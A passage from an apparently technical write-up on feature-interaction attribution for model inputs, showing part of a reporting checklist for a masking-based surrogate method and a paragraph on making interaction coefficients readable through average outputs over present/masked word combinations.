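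| R² on new masks for each input, with the noise ceiling | No |
| R² of a single-feature regression on the same masks | No |
| The surrogate's error on the full input and on lightly masked ones | No |
| An estimate of each listed interaction from new masks | No |
| The energy at low and high orders, measured without the surrogate | No |
| The smallest interaction that the method reliably finds | No |
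| Every output, placeholder and setting tried | No |

The coefficients also need to be put in a more readable form. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* points out that researchers find Boolean interactions hard to interpret, and that the human annotations used to check SPEX are sets of words that don't record interactions. For a pair of words, the average outputs for the four combinations of present and masked are easier to read than the coefficient. In the review, the output averages −3 when only one of "never" and "fails" is present and 3 when both are, which shows the double negative directly. To interpret the coefficient of 2.5, the reader has to know the sign convention.
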